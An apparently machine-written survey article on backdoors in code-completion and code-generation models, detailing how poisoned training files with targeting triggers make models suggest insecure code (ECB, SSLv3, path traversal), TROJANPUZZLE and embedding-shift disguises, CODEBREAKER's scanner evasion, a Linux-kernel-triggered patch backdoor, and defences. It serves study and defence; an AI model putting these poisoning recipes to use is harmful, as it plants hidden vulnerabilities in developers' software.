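# Backdoors in code-generation and code-completion models

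## Code models, their training data and the idea of a backdoor

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to complete, write, search, summarise or check code. Programmers use these models through suggestions in an editor and, more recently, as agents that edit files and run commands on their own. A backdoor in a code model is hidden behaviour, acquired in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The model otherwise writes ordinary code, but the cue makes it write vulnerable or malicious code, and a programmer who accepts the suggestion adds that code to their own software.

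Given the text so far, a code model predicts the next token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) by assigning a probability to each possible one. The surrounding software builds a completion by choosing likely tokens one after another. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the predictions fit the examples. When the model recommends an encryption setting, the recommendation comes from what tended to follow similar lines in its training data, not from a rule that someone wrote. Anyone who can change the examples, or the weights themselves, can therefore influence the recommendation.

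### The stages of training, and who can reach them

Pre-training comes first and uses the most data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens. Its code portion combines permissively licensed files from public repositories (a repository is a project's files together with their history), web pages that contain code, and synthetic examples. The developers removed duplicate files. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a general base model on trillions more tokens, including roughly 600 billion tokens of whole repositories, as well as many pull requests (changes that contributors propose to a project). A model's developer picks the sources and filters, but strangers wrote the files, so anyone who owns a public repository, submits a pull request or publishes a web page could contribute training data.

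Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In instruction tuning, a type of fine-tuning, each example pairs a plain-language request with a good answer. Outsiders have fewer ways to tamper with the data at this stage, but some remain. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a general-purpose model, describes an instruction mix drawn partly from public data. The Qwen Team used in-house material, recorded sequences of agent actions that had passed an execution check, and question-and-answer data based on documentation. They also had an agent play the user and try out the proposed code, and they discarded answers that failed. Such a check removes broken code, but insecure code usually runs, so removing it requires a separate filter. The team describes one for the documentation-based answers.

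The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a shift from learning from examples to learning from outcomes. The model writes a program, a verifier runs it against test cases, and the result sets the reward. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), the reward depends only on whether a test script passes. Code written by strangers also enters training at this stage. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 training environments built from real bug reports and pull requests across thousands of repositories. The strangers' work supplies both the problem and the test, and if the test checks only function, an insecure solution earns the same reward as a secure one.

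Companies also build on models from other companies, and hobbyists publish their own fine-tuned versions on public hubs. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden manipulation of AI models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) identify public datasets and third-party models as the openings for an attacker. They judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet them all.

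### Trigger, payload and poison rate

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI agents, traces the idea of a backdoor from image recognition, where a small patch in a picture activated a hidden misclassification rule, to language models and then to agents. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. It is then trained on added examples that open with a short, arbitrary phrase and whose target response agrees with the user's suggestion. The resulting model still names Lima as the capital of Peru, unless the prompt opens with the phrase and the user suggests Quito, in which case it agrees. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

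Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, put the definition formally. A backdoor has a trigger τ, which inserts the cue into an input x; a payload π, which turns the desired output y into the output the attacker wants; and a poison rate ρ. From a clean corpus D the attacker takes a subset S containing a share ρ of the examples, and makes poisoned versions of them:

Dₚ = { (τ(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S }

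Training then runs on D and Dₚ together. Because the clean originals stay in the corpus, the model gets the same task with the cue and without it, and the cue is what separates the two outcomes. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ* for the weights after poisoning, a working backdoor must meet two conditions:

- f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ₀): on clean input, the output is about what it would have been anyway.
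- f(τ(x); θ*) = π(y): on triggered input, the output is the payload.

A trigger can look like ordinary code or comments. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, lists variable names, words in comments and snippets of dead code (code that never affects the program's result). The victim can also be the one who types the trigger. In the attack described in *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), the attacker has no access to the victim's files, so the trigger has to be something programmers write of their own accord, such as the line where they choose an encryption mode. In that case, "clean input" means all the other lines.

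Poison rates are easy to misread because papers use different denominators. Syros and colleagues count poisoned examples against the clean corpus, then add one unpoisoned counterpart for each poisoned example, so a stated rate of 50% means that a quarter of the final training mixture is poisoned. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) put 160 poisoned files, derived from only ten originals, into a fine-tuning set of 80,000 and report the rate as 0.2% of the whole set. Percentages are also not comparable across stages of training, since 0.2% of the Mellum2 corpus would be some 21 billion tokens.

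### Poisoning the data or poisoning the model

In data poisoning, the attacker plants crafted examples in the training data but has no other access to the training. In model poisoning, the attacker trains or edits the model directly and then distributes it. Schuster and colleagues distinguish the two by the access each requires. Any of the thousands of people whose repositories are in the training corpus could poison the data, but poisoning the model requires a position in the supply chain, such as control of the editor plugin that hosts the model or the cloud server that trains it.

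A data poisoner must get poisoned examples past the developer's selection and filtering, and cannot choose how the model is trained. A model poisoner controls both the data and the training, but has to get somebody to install the resulting model. Syros and colleagues study an attacker who selects the data, training method, trigger and payload, publishes the weights, and then cannot control who runs them or with what software. Their attack uses poisoned examples, but it is model poisoning by the definition here because the same person prepares the examples and runs the training.

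### Neighbouring problems

Prompt injection can look like a backdoor from the outside. An attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or a file, and an untampered model follows it. With a backdoor, the unwanted behaviour is stored in the weights, and as *Lazare, veni foras* points out, the content that triggers it can be benign and contain no instruction. A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands would then find nothing. Replacing the model with a clean copy removes a backdoor, but an injected instruction stays in the file and may work on the new copy too. Adversarial examples are also used against a model while it is in use. Chen and colleagues describe them as small changes to an input, such as a renamed variable, that exploit weaknesses the model already had.

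A conventional backdoor is part of a program's code, such as a line that accepts a secret password, so someone can find it by reading the code. Schuster and colleagues note that in common development practice, every line of production code is reviewed and can be traced to a particular developer's change, which makes it hard for a rogue employee to insert a backdoor. A model's weights are numbers that a reviewer cannot read like code, and they have no comparable record of changes because they come from continuous training and teams typically do not track their history.

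Backdoors are hardest to distinguish from insecure code that models write by accident. Security specialists classify such mistakes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. CWE-22, for example, is path traversal. If a website lets customers download invoices from one folder but does not check the file name they request, a visitor can request a name that leads out of the folder to someone else's documents. Developers look for known faults with static analysis, which checks code without running it. For example, if a web page greets visitors by the name they typed but does not first make that text safe to display, a visitor can enter a script instead of a name and have it run in a browser. Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, has a rule that flags one Python call known to omit this step. The rule flags the call regardless of who wrote it,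 so an alert is not evidence of poisoning.

Before poisoning anything, Aghakhani and colleagues measured how often a code model produced vulnerable code by accident. On 40 prompts where a programmer was about to serve a file, the model produced the path-traversal weakness for one prompt (2.5%) with one suggestion per prompt, and for five (12.5%) with ten. It never produced two of the other three weaknesses they studied. An attack result means little without this baseline. Reese and colleagues also describe what they call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data without anyone planting them and that an attacker might still exploit.

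### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload. Syros and colleagues write it as Pr[f(τ(x); θ*) = π(y)]. Their false-trigger rate, Pr[f(x; θ*) = π(y)], is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model produces the payload. An attacker wants a success rate near one and a false-trigger rate near zero. Even a small false-trigger rate matters because nearly all prompts are ordinary. At a rate of 1%, a thousand ordinary prompts yield ten stray payloads on average, and each could expose the backdoor. Even with a false-trigger rate of zero, a poisoned model can fail the clean-input condition by becoming noticeably worse at programming, so researchers also test poisoned models on normal tasks.

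The definition of a successful attack varies from paper to paper. Schuster and colleagues report how often the insecure option is the model's top suggestion, and how much probability the model gives it. Aghakhani and colleagues use attack@k, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the first k suggestions contains the payload. This gives a much higher figure than the rate per suggestion. If a model produces the payload in 5% of its suggestions and each suggestion is an independent draw, the chance of at least one bad suggestion in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A programmer who takes the first suggestion has a 5% chance of getting the payload.

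The share of suggestions that are insecure can't be reliably calculated from the published share of sets that contain at least one. For their simplest attack, Aghakhani and colleagues report that 41.88% of sets of ten suggestions contained at least one insecure suggestion, averaged over four weaknesses. If every suggestion had the same independent chance of being insecure, that chance would be about 5.3%, and about 93% of sets of fifty would contain at least one. They measured 56.88%. The prompts evidently differ a good deal, with some producing the payload often and others almost never. The figure at ten is compatible with a per-suggestion rate as low as 4%, if each successful set held one insecure suggestion, or as high as 42%, if all ten were insecure. They also sampled at three settings of randomness and reported the best result.

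### From one token to a command

In 2020 the payload could be as small as the name of an encryption mode, which a programmer picked from a short list. By 2023 models were completing whole function bodies, so Aghakhani and colleagues planted payloads several tokens long. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to act on its own inside working repositories. Such a model is the core of a coding agent, and a surrounding program called the harness carries out its tool calls. Syros and colleagues study a backdoor that makes a model issue a harmful tool call, which the harness executes, often with the user's privileges.

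## Poisoning an autocompleter against one repository or developer

In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, published at USENIX Security in 2021, the attacker cannot edit the victim's files, so the attack starts from decisions that programmers make on a single line and often get wrong anyway. The paper uses three such decisions.

One decision is which mode to use with a block cipher such as AES, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks. The payload is ECB, a naive mode that encrypts every block separately, so identical blocks of plaintext produce identical blocks of ciphertext and patterns in the data survive. Another is which protocol version to use for an encrypted network connection. The payload is SSLv3, an obsolete version that lets someone positioned between the two parties steal web credentials. Python's naming helps the attacker because the safe and most common option is called PROTOCOL_SSLv23,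 even though it excludes both SSLv2 and SSLv3. The remaining decision is how many rounds of computation a program uses to turn a password into an encryption key. Anyone guessing the password has to repeat those rounds for every guess, so a count well below the minimum of 1,000 that the paper cites makes guessing faster.

### Building the poisoned files

The attacker uses simple text patterns to search popular repositories for lines where programmers make the decision the attacker wants to influence, here the choice of encryption mode. To target all users, the attacker copies ordinary files at random, inserts one of these lines into each, and replaces the programmer's choice with the payload, ECB. A model trained on enough of these files recommends ECB wherever a programmer picks an encryption mode.

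To attack one target, the attacker also needs a way to mark a file as the target's, which Schuster and colleagues call a targeting feature. This is a name, or a passage of up to five lines, that occurs near the top of many of the target's files but rarely in other files. A copyright line can identify a company, an author line can identify a developer, and an import of the project's own module can identify a repository. The feature had to be near the top because these autocompleters used only the code before the cursor.

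To find the features, the attacker lists every name and short passage in the first 15% of each target file, then discards any that also occur in a random sample of at least 200 files from other projects. The attacker then repeatedly picks the remaining feature that covers the most files not yet covered, and stops when no feature would add more than three files. Two module names cover 77% of the files in vj4, a platform for programming contests, and a single author line covers 92% of those in Sugar Tensor, a machine-learning library. None of these features appeared in 1,000 files that the researchers drew from other repositories.

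The poisoned files then fall into three groups:

- Insecure examples contain a targeting feature and, within five lines of it, the decision completed with the payload.
- Secure examples contain the same decision without the feature, completed with a safe option such as CBC, another encryption mode.
- Accuracy-preserving examples use the same programming module for other purposes. Without them the model might learn to follow every mention of the encryption module with ECB or CBC.

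The secure examples make the attack targeted, because only the feature separates them from the insecure ones. All three groups start from the same 800 files, which gives up to 2,400 poisoned files per attack. The researchers kept every file syntactically valid, since a broken file would be easy to spot. They let the inserted lines break the program's function, because nobody runs training files to see whether they work.

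### Two small autocompleters

Schuster and colleagues tested the attack on two designs. GPT-2, with a little over 100 million parameters, takes raw text as input, including comments. Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor, works on the code's syntax tree instead. It ignores comments and predicts only attributes (the names that follow a dot, such as an encryption mode), so the researchers could not test it on the number of password rounds.

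They took the 3,400 most-starred usable Python repositories on GitHub, trained both models on 2,800 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. Training each model took 15 hours or less on a single graphics card.

For model poisoning, they fine-tuned an already trained model on the poisoned files, with a training signal only at the completions they wanted to control. For data poisoning, they added the poisoned files to the corpus and trained a model from scratch. Targeted data poisoning on GPT-2 used a larger dose of 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure examples per repository, with the feature repeated eleven times in each insecure file and no accuracy-preserving examples. Each model carried attacks on three repositories at once, so its corpus contained about 18,000 poisoned files, many more than the abstract's phrase "a few specially-crafted files" suggests. The paper gives the corpus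 size in repositories, not files, so the poison rate can't be calculated from these counts.

### What the poisoned models suggested

Three case studies applied model poisoning to GPT-2, using decisions that programmers had already made in real projects. In basicRAT, a research tool for controlling computers remotely, the targeting feature was just the formatting habit of following a standard encoding line with a gap and an empty comment. Before the attack, GPT-2 gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%, and afterwards it gave ECB 100.0%. In NetEase, a music downloader whose files open with a comment naming the project, the probability of ECB also rose from 3.8% to 100.0%. In Remi, an interface library whose files import its own module, the probability of SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2%.

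These probabilities cover only a short list of options, because a static analyser had first removed every option that Python would not accept there. Outside the targets, the payload became less likely. On files from other projects that choose a protocol version, the average probability of SSLv3 fell from 12.4% to 0.7%, but the researchers had only four such files, and four more for encryption modes. A reviewer of the paper also noticed that basicRAT and NetEase had misused cryptography in other ways before the attack, so an investigator who found ECB in either project would have had little reason to suspect the autocompleter.

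The larger experiment covered ten repositories for model poisoning and nine of them for data poisoning. The table gives the share of test files in which the payload was GPT-2's top suggestion after the attack. Before the attack, that share never exceeded 3.7%.

| Payload | Model poisoning, no target | Model poisoning, one target: inside / outside it | Data poisoning, no target | Data poisoning, one target: inside / outside it |
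|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 100.0% | 73.6% / 0.3% | 100.0% | 49.5% / 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | 93.0% | 69.6% / 0.8% | 90.5% | 46.3% / 25.0% |
| Too few password rounds | 100.0% | 71.5% / 0.1% | 77.4% | 37.7% / 25.4% |

The paper's best-known figures come from model poisoning, which raised ECB from 0% to 73% in a targeted repository and from 0% to 100% without a target. Data poisoning, which only requires publishing files, is nearly as effective in untargeted attacks but much less precise in targeted ones. It made ECB the top suggestion in about half of the target's test files and in more than a fifth of everyone else's. An attacker who used it to reach one company would also spread the weakness to many unrelated projects, where somebody may notice it.

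The attacks had inconsistent results on Pythia. Untargeted model poisoning made SSLv3 the top suggestion in 92.7% of files but ECB in only 0.1%, although ECB was always among the top five. Targeted data poisoning was more selective for SSLv3 on Pythia than it had been on GPT-2, making it the top suggestion 96.7% of the time inside the targets and 11.7% outside. That result comes from three repositories, and the same attack never made ECB the top suggestion. How well a targeted attack works evidently depends on the model and the payload, and the paper does not explain why.

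The attack barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Before it, GPT-2's top five suggestions included the attribute the programmer had actually used 92.7% of the time. After most kinds of model poisoning the figure was about 92%, and the lowest average was 91.1%, for the targeted ECB attack. Data poisoning did not change it. Accuracy fell more close to the payload. In data-poisoned models, the share of correct top suggestions for other attributes of the same modules fell from 41% to 29% for the connection module and from 60% to 50% for the encryption module. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, which did not use accuracy-preserving examples, the share fell from 21% to zero. A developer who tested the model only on encryption code might have noticed the problem.

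### How far the test resembles an attack

An autocompleter completes code written after the model was trained, so a real attacker would have to learn the features from an old version of the project and hope that later files contain them too. Schuster and colleagues took the features from a repository's files and then tested the attack on the same files. They justify this by noting that one feature often appears in dozens of a project's files, sometimes all of them. It is fair to assume that new files will also import the project's central module or carry a mandatory copyright notice. But an author line stops working when somebody else creates the file, and a formatting habit could disappear when a developer changes editors. The researchers could have measured how often features carry over to new files by taking them from an older version of each repository and testing on a newer one.

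They also chose target repositories that suited the attack, where at most three features covered at least 75% of the files. Three features could cover over half of the files in only about 50% of the more than 200 repositories they examined for coverage, or 60% if comments counted. The percentages in the table therefore describe projects where a few textual features cover most of the files. They also name developers and companies as possible targets and show lines that would identify them, but do not measure an attack on either.

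The test files in the larger experiment were partly synthetic. Few projects choose an encryption mode in many places, so the researchers inserted lines that do so at random positions in files that match a targeting feature. Some of those files would never have encrypted anything, and a model might behave differently where the surrounding code leads up to the choice of mode. The insertions did not necessarily make the attack look more effective. In the poisoned files, the choice came within five lines of the feature, but in a test file it could be far below, which may be why the result was 73.6% in the larger experiment and 100% in the case studies. The case studies are better evidence that the attack works on natural code, but there are only three.

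The experiments did not test whether programmers would accept the suggestion. Later suggestions in a file tend to repeat the programmer's first choice, so accepting or rejecting one suggestion could determine the encryption mode for the whole file.

### The defences they tried

Some checks need no access to the model. The 800 poisoned files total 180,000 lines on average. Only 1.5% of repositories are that large, but they contain about 42% of the training code, so a developer can't simply exclude them. The attacker can also spread the files over several repositories. The researchers tried MOSS, a program that detects copied code, on five poisoning sets. On average, it matched 42 lines between the target's files and the poisoned ones, and 46 between the target's files and random ones. A filter could look for triplicate files or a passage repeated exactly eleven times, but the attacker could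 evade it by varying how the files are constructed. Clean models assign equally high confidence to common idioms, so very high confidence doesn't indicate poisoning. In a trial of untargeted model poisoning, the researchers also held confidence in the payload at around 50% by mixing in safe answers.

They expected one check to work but did not run it. A project would extract its own targeting features and search the training corpus for outside files that contain them. This check would have to be repeated for each project and each developer, including those whose code is private.

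They then tested two methods that look for traces of poisoned files in a model's internal activity, activation clustering and spectral signatures. They gave the defender the attacker's own poisoned files for calibration, which no real defender would have. Activation clustering caught between 73% and 100% of the poisoned files but also flagged between 34% and 88% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures caught between 39% and 100% and flagged between 18% and 90%. In the most favourable case, the targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, spectral signatures found every poisoned file but also flagged 17.8% of the clean ones. A developer with more training code than they need might accept losing that much, but can't know beforehand which case applies.

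Fine-pruning, which removes rarely active units from the model and retrains it on trusted code, did much better. On GPT-2 it cut ECB as the top suggestion from 100% to 0% and SSLv3 from 93.0% to 0.1%, and it also worked against data poisoning. Top-five accuracy fell from between 91% and 93% to about 90%. On Pythia accuracy fell from roughly 88% to 82%, and after the untargeted attack, fine-pruning still left SSLv3 as the top suggestion in 37.7% of files. Schuster and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy disqualifying and call existing defences "largely ineffective". That judgment is reasonable for Pythia but seems too harsh for GPT-2, since a bank or a hospital might well accept losing two points of accuracy to remove a backdoor. It would, however, need a supply of code known to be clean.

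### A whole codebase as the trigger

Backdoors that recognise their target also work in newer models much larger than GPT-2 and Pythia. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted one in each of five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Two came from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, and they ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The trigger is code from the Linux kernel. Each model receives a bug report with the faulty source code and has to write a patch. The patch fixes the bug and, only if the code is from the kernel, also adds a line that writes the word "Hacked" to the system log.

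Mada used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were kernel fixes with the extra line, a poison rate of 32%. Another 787 showed the same bugs and fixes in other C projects and other operating-system kernels, without the line. Like the secure examples in Schuster and colleagues' attack, these serve to tie the payload to the target, in this case Linux, rather than to C code or kernels in general. The remaining examples were 775 fixes in Python, JavaScript and Go and 136 real patches from the company's own work. Training ran on a single GPU and took between 14 minutes and a few hours. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30 but doesn't make clear whether that covers one model or all five.

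The results were the same for every model. The line appeared in every patch for the 613 kernel prompts and in no patch for the 328 other prompts. The original models never produced it. Of the kernel prompts, 463 concerned files that Mada had kept out of training. Every patch still contained the correct fix.

The perfect scores come from a test whose 463 prompts were drawn from only four kernel files. Mada writes that the result holds across nine kernel subsystems, but the four files belong to only four subsystems. The two patches printed as examples carry the paths of real kernel files, but their code is a few lines long and looks written for the exercise. The model may therefore have learned to recognise little more than a file path. Mada says that the model uses paths and coding style together, but reports no test that separates them, such as kernel code without its path or other code under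 a kernel path. Mada also writes that the extra line is never the first in a function, but it is the first in one of the post's two examples.

The payload is also easy, because the added line is always the same and does no harm. A real attacker would want a weakness that suits the surrounding function and that a reviewer would miss. The absence of false triggers in 328 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, even if the prompts were independent. The experiment also tests only model poisoning, since the person running the training poisoned nearly a third of the examples. It doesn't test whether someone who can only publish files could aim the attack this precisely, which is where the attack on GPT-2 was weakest.

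These results come from a post that the company AISLE published about its own test on 28 July 2026. AISLE sells a security product that customers can run on their own premises with a model of their choice, and the post ends by advertising it and promising a follow-up on detection. The central claim, that one person with one GPU can give a downloaded model a narrow and reliable behavior, is believable on the evidence. The 100% and 0% figures apply only to this test.

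Press reports from the same month describe a different experiment from AISLE's, in which a backdoor cost less than $100. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"), wrote about it ten days before AISLE's post appeared and credits Katie Paxton-Fear. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, which makes the static-analysis tool of that name. She needed ten poisoned examples and about an hour to make a model write code that lets an outsider run commands on the machine.

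Neither article names the model, gives a success rate or mentions a trigger. Antipov reports that the dangerous behaviour persisted with new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, which sounds more like a model that has become generally insecure than a backdoor in the sense used here. Such a model would be easier to catch because ordinary test prompts would expose the fault. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model.

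## Hiding insecure code from static analysis

Schuster and colleagues' attack puts the insecure line in the poisoned training files as ordinary code, where a scanner can find it. Aghakhani and colleagues call their version of this attack SIMPLE. One of its payloads was a Python call that leaves a web page open to a visitor's script, a weakness called cross-site scripting. Semgrep's rule for that call found every poisoned file, so a developer who ran the rule on the training data could have deleted them all before training began.

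Developers can also scan later, checking the model's suggestions or the finished program. Aghakhani and colleagues' two other attacks, COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE, only evade the scan of the training data. The poisoned model still suggests the insecure call in plain form, and the same Semgrep rule flags it. CODEBREAKER, which another group published in 2024, disguises the suggestion as well.

### Poisoned examples in comments

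Scanners generally ignore comments, which never run, and docstrings, the blocks of text that describe what a Python function does. Training data usually includes both along with the code, so COVERT puts the poisoned example in a docstring. If the docstring held only the payload, the model would learn to suggest the payload in docstrings, so the attacker moves the entire file there, including the harmless lines that lead up to the payload. When a programmer later writes similar lines as real code, the model continues them with the payload.

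Stripping comments and docstrings before training would defeat COVERT, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, the paper that introduces CODEBREAKER. But developers usually keep comments because they help a model connect plain language with code. Developers can instead keep the comments and search them. COVERT's files contain the payload word for word, so a text search for the insecure call finds them. A developer could also extract any code from the docstrings and run the scanner on it.

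### Leaving out the telltale word

TROJANPUZZLE defeats the text search by never including the complete payload in the poisoned data. The attacker picks one suspicious word in the payload that also tends to occur earlier in the victims' files, typically in an import line. The attacker then makes 16 copies of each original file, again inside docstrings. In each copy, the attacker replaces the suspicious word with a different random word, both in the earlier line and in the payload.

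Suppose a model is trained on sixteen letters that are identical except that each greets a different person and repeats the name in its last line. The model learns to copy the name from the greeting, because this predicts the last line of every letter, while memorising one name doesn't help with the next letter. It will then copy even a name that appeared in none of the letters. Similarly, when a programmer's import line contains the word missing from the payload, the model copies it into the payload and completes the insecure call.

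Transformers, the type of neural network behind all major code models, are well suited to reusing a word from earlier in a file. Their attention layers weigh earlier tokens by relevance when predicting the next one, so a word from far up the file can determine what comes next. Predicting ordinary code requires the same ability, because programmers reuse variable names, so the poisoned copies only have to teach the model where to apply it.

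The attack fails if the prompt doesn't contain the missing word. Aghakhani and colleagues found the word in 98% of relevant files for cross-site scripting, 92% for unsafe deserialization (loading a data file in a way that can run commands hidden in it) and 88% for path traversal. For SQL injection, where a visitor's input becomes part of a database command, the figure was only 37%. Yan and colleagues argue that this requirement makes TROJANPUZZLE hard to trigger in practice. The high percentages for three of the four weaknesses are evidence against this, but an attacker who wants a different payload may not find an import line that contains the needed word.

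### How often the three attacks worked

Aghakhani and colleagues tested all three attacks on the 350-million- and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, at a poison rate of 0.2%. For each weakness, they took 40 files that the model had not seen and cut each one off just before the programmer's secure choice. The table gives the share of these prompts for which at least one suggestion contained the payload, averaged over the four weaknesses and three passes through the training data.

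| Attack | 350M model, ten suggestions | 350M model, fifty suggestions | 2.7B model, ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 41.88% | 56.88% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.58% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 20.42% | 38.54% | 18.54% |

The original small model's mistakes average 3.75% for ten suggestions and 5.6% for fifty, so even TROJANPUZZLE raised the rate several times over. Hiding the payload in docstrings barely lowered the success rate here, while concealing a word halved it at ten suggestions. Yan and colleagues found a much larger drop when they repeated the attacks for cross-site scripting with a particular comment as the trigger. After one pass, SIMPLE produced the payload in 154 of 400 suggestions, COVERT in 25 and TROJANPUZZLE in 14.

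Success rates also differed widely between weaknesses, which the averages don't show. On path traversal, TROJANPUZZLE succeeded on up to 55% of prompts with ten suggestions per prompt. Cross-site scripting was the hardest for all three attacks, which Aghakhani and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the payload. It occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, compared with 504 times for the path-traversal payload.

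Diluting the poisoned files made little difference. Doubling the size of the set while keeping the same poisoned files lowered the poisoning rate to 0.1%, and the success rates at ten suggestions were 36.25%, 34.79% and 20.0%. For path traversal, lowering the poisoning rate further to 0.067% made no significant difference. Within this range, the number of poisoned files seems to matter more than their share. To the researchers' surprise, longer training weakened the backdoor. After ten passes, TROJANPUZZLE's success rate on path traversal had fallen from over 50% to 17.5%.

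### Translating a word instead of copying it

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, treat TROJANPUZZLE's copying as the simplest case of a broader method. They wanted triggers that identify a group of users, such as the licence notice at the top of a company's files. Copying requires a notice that shares a word with the payload, and they found a suitable one for only three of the seven weaknesses they studied. They therefore devised an attack in which a word in the trigger stands for a different word in the payload.

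The attack relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Because they are numbers, one can subtract one token from another and add the difference to a third. Write φ(t) for the embedding of a token t. The attacker picks any token tₒ in the trigger and the token t_b that the poisoned files must not show in the payload, and computes

d = φ(t_b) − φ(tₒ)

In each poisoned file, a random token t replaces tₒ in the trigger, and the payload contains the token whose embedding is closest to φ(t) + d. Training on many such pairs teaches the model the shift d. When a victim's file contains the real tₒ, the model applies the same shift and produces t_b, which completes the insecure call. The attacker needs to know the model's embeddings only approximately and can use those of a related model. Rubel and colleagues used the embeddings of the smallest CodeGen model to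 attack all three sizes.

Without the disguise, Semgrep's rules flagged between 1,120 and 2,810 files in each of seven sets of poisoned files. With it, they flagged none in five sets and 80 files in each of the other two, because of a fault that one of the original files already contained. However, the substituted word usually turns the payload into a call to a function, or a reference to a setting, that does not exist. Semgrep's rules don't check for that, and Python accepts such a file until somebody runs it, but a filter that looked up every name in the relevant library should detect it.

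Stripping comments from the training files would have left the payload, which was in the code itself, but removed the trigger, which was a licence notice in a comment. Without the trigger, the model could not have learned the shift. An attacker could keep the trigger from being stripped by using a line of code instead.

Rubel and colleagues also tested word substitution directly by putting a random word in the trigger and checking whether the poisoned model reproduced it at the right place in the payload. With the copying attack on path traversal, the word appeared there in 62% of suggestions from the 350-million-parameter model, 73% from the 2-billion-parameter model and 76% from the 6-billion-parameter model. It never appeared there without the trigger. The ability to substitute words, which TROJANPUZZLE depends on, therefore grew with model size.

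The actual attack did not become more successful as model size increased. When the payload was an insecurely low number of password-hashing rounds, the copying attack worked in 68% of suggestions on the smallest model but in only 2% and 19% on the two larger ones. The trigger was a copyright notice with the year 2023, which the model processes as two tokens, 20 and 23. The payload needed only the 20, but the larger models tended to write out the whole year, giving 2,023 rounds, which is above the recommended minimum of 1,000.

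Most of these experiments poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data, far more than Aghakhani and colleagues did. At 0.2%, the copying attack on path traversal produced an insecure suggestion for 35% of prompts with the trigger and 36% without it, about twice the rate of a model trained on clean data. The poison had made the model less secure in general but had not taught it to respond to the trigger. At 1%, the rates were 83% with the trigger and 17% without it.

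The next table shows the share of all suggestions, not of prompts, that contained the payload in the translating attack at 2%.

| Weakness | 350M: with / without trigger | 2B: with / without | 6B: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% / 7% | 77% / 7% | 73% / 6% |
| ECB encryption | 57% / 5% | 69% / 9% | 13% / 12% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 41% / 5% | 14% / 3% | 12% / 1% |
| Skipped certificate check | 17% / 5% | 15% / 4% | 22% / 11% |
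| Too few password rounds | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 0% / 1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The paper claims that the method applies to any vulnerability in any context. An attacker can construct the poisoned files for any combination, but the trigger made a significant difference in only six of these eighteen cases by the researchers' stricter test. On the largest model, only path traversal passed that test. In a further variant, numbers in the trigger determine which words of the prompt the model assembles into a payload. This variant needed a 10% poisoning rate and worked well only with a choice of three to five words.

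Disguising the files does not protect the backdoor once it is in the model. Fine-pruning, which had worked on Schuster and colleagues' GPT-2 models, reduced the success of Rubel and colleagues' copying attack on path traversal from 66% of suggestions to 12%, about what the model produced without the trigger. It was less effective in Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, where TROJANPUZZLE still worked on 25% of path-traversal prompts, down from 55%. Rubel and colleagues retrained on 3 gigabytes of clean code, roughly thirty times as much as the 10,000 files Aghakhani and colleagues used, which may account for the difference.

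### Insecure suggestions that pass the scanner

A team that scans every suggestion can catch all the attacks described so far, because the model eventually writes the insecure call in its usual form. CODEBREAKER changes that form. The attacker rewrites the insecure code so that it does the same thing but no longer matches a scanner's rules, and trains the model to suggest the rewritten version. Yan and colleagues began by examining 247 vulnerabilities that Semgrep can detect, and sorted the rules into three kinds:

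- String matching looks for a particular piece of text, such as the name of an obsolete function. It misses the function if the name does not appear in the file in that form, for instance because the program puts it together while running.
- Constant analysis looks for a dangerous fixed value, such as an encryption key that is too short or a security check that someone has switched off. It works when the value is written out. If the program calculates the value, the scanner would have to do the calculation too.
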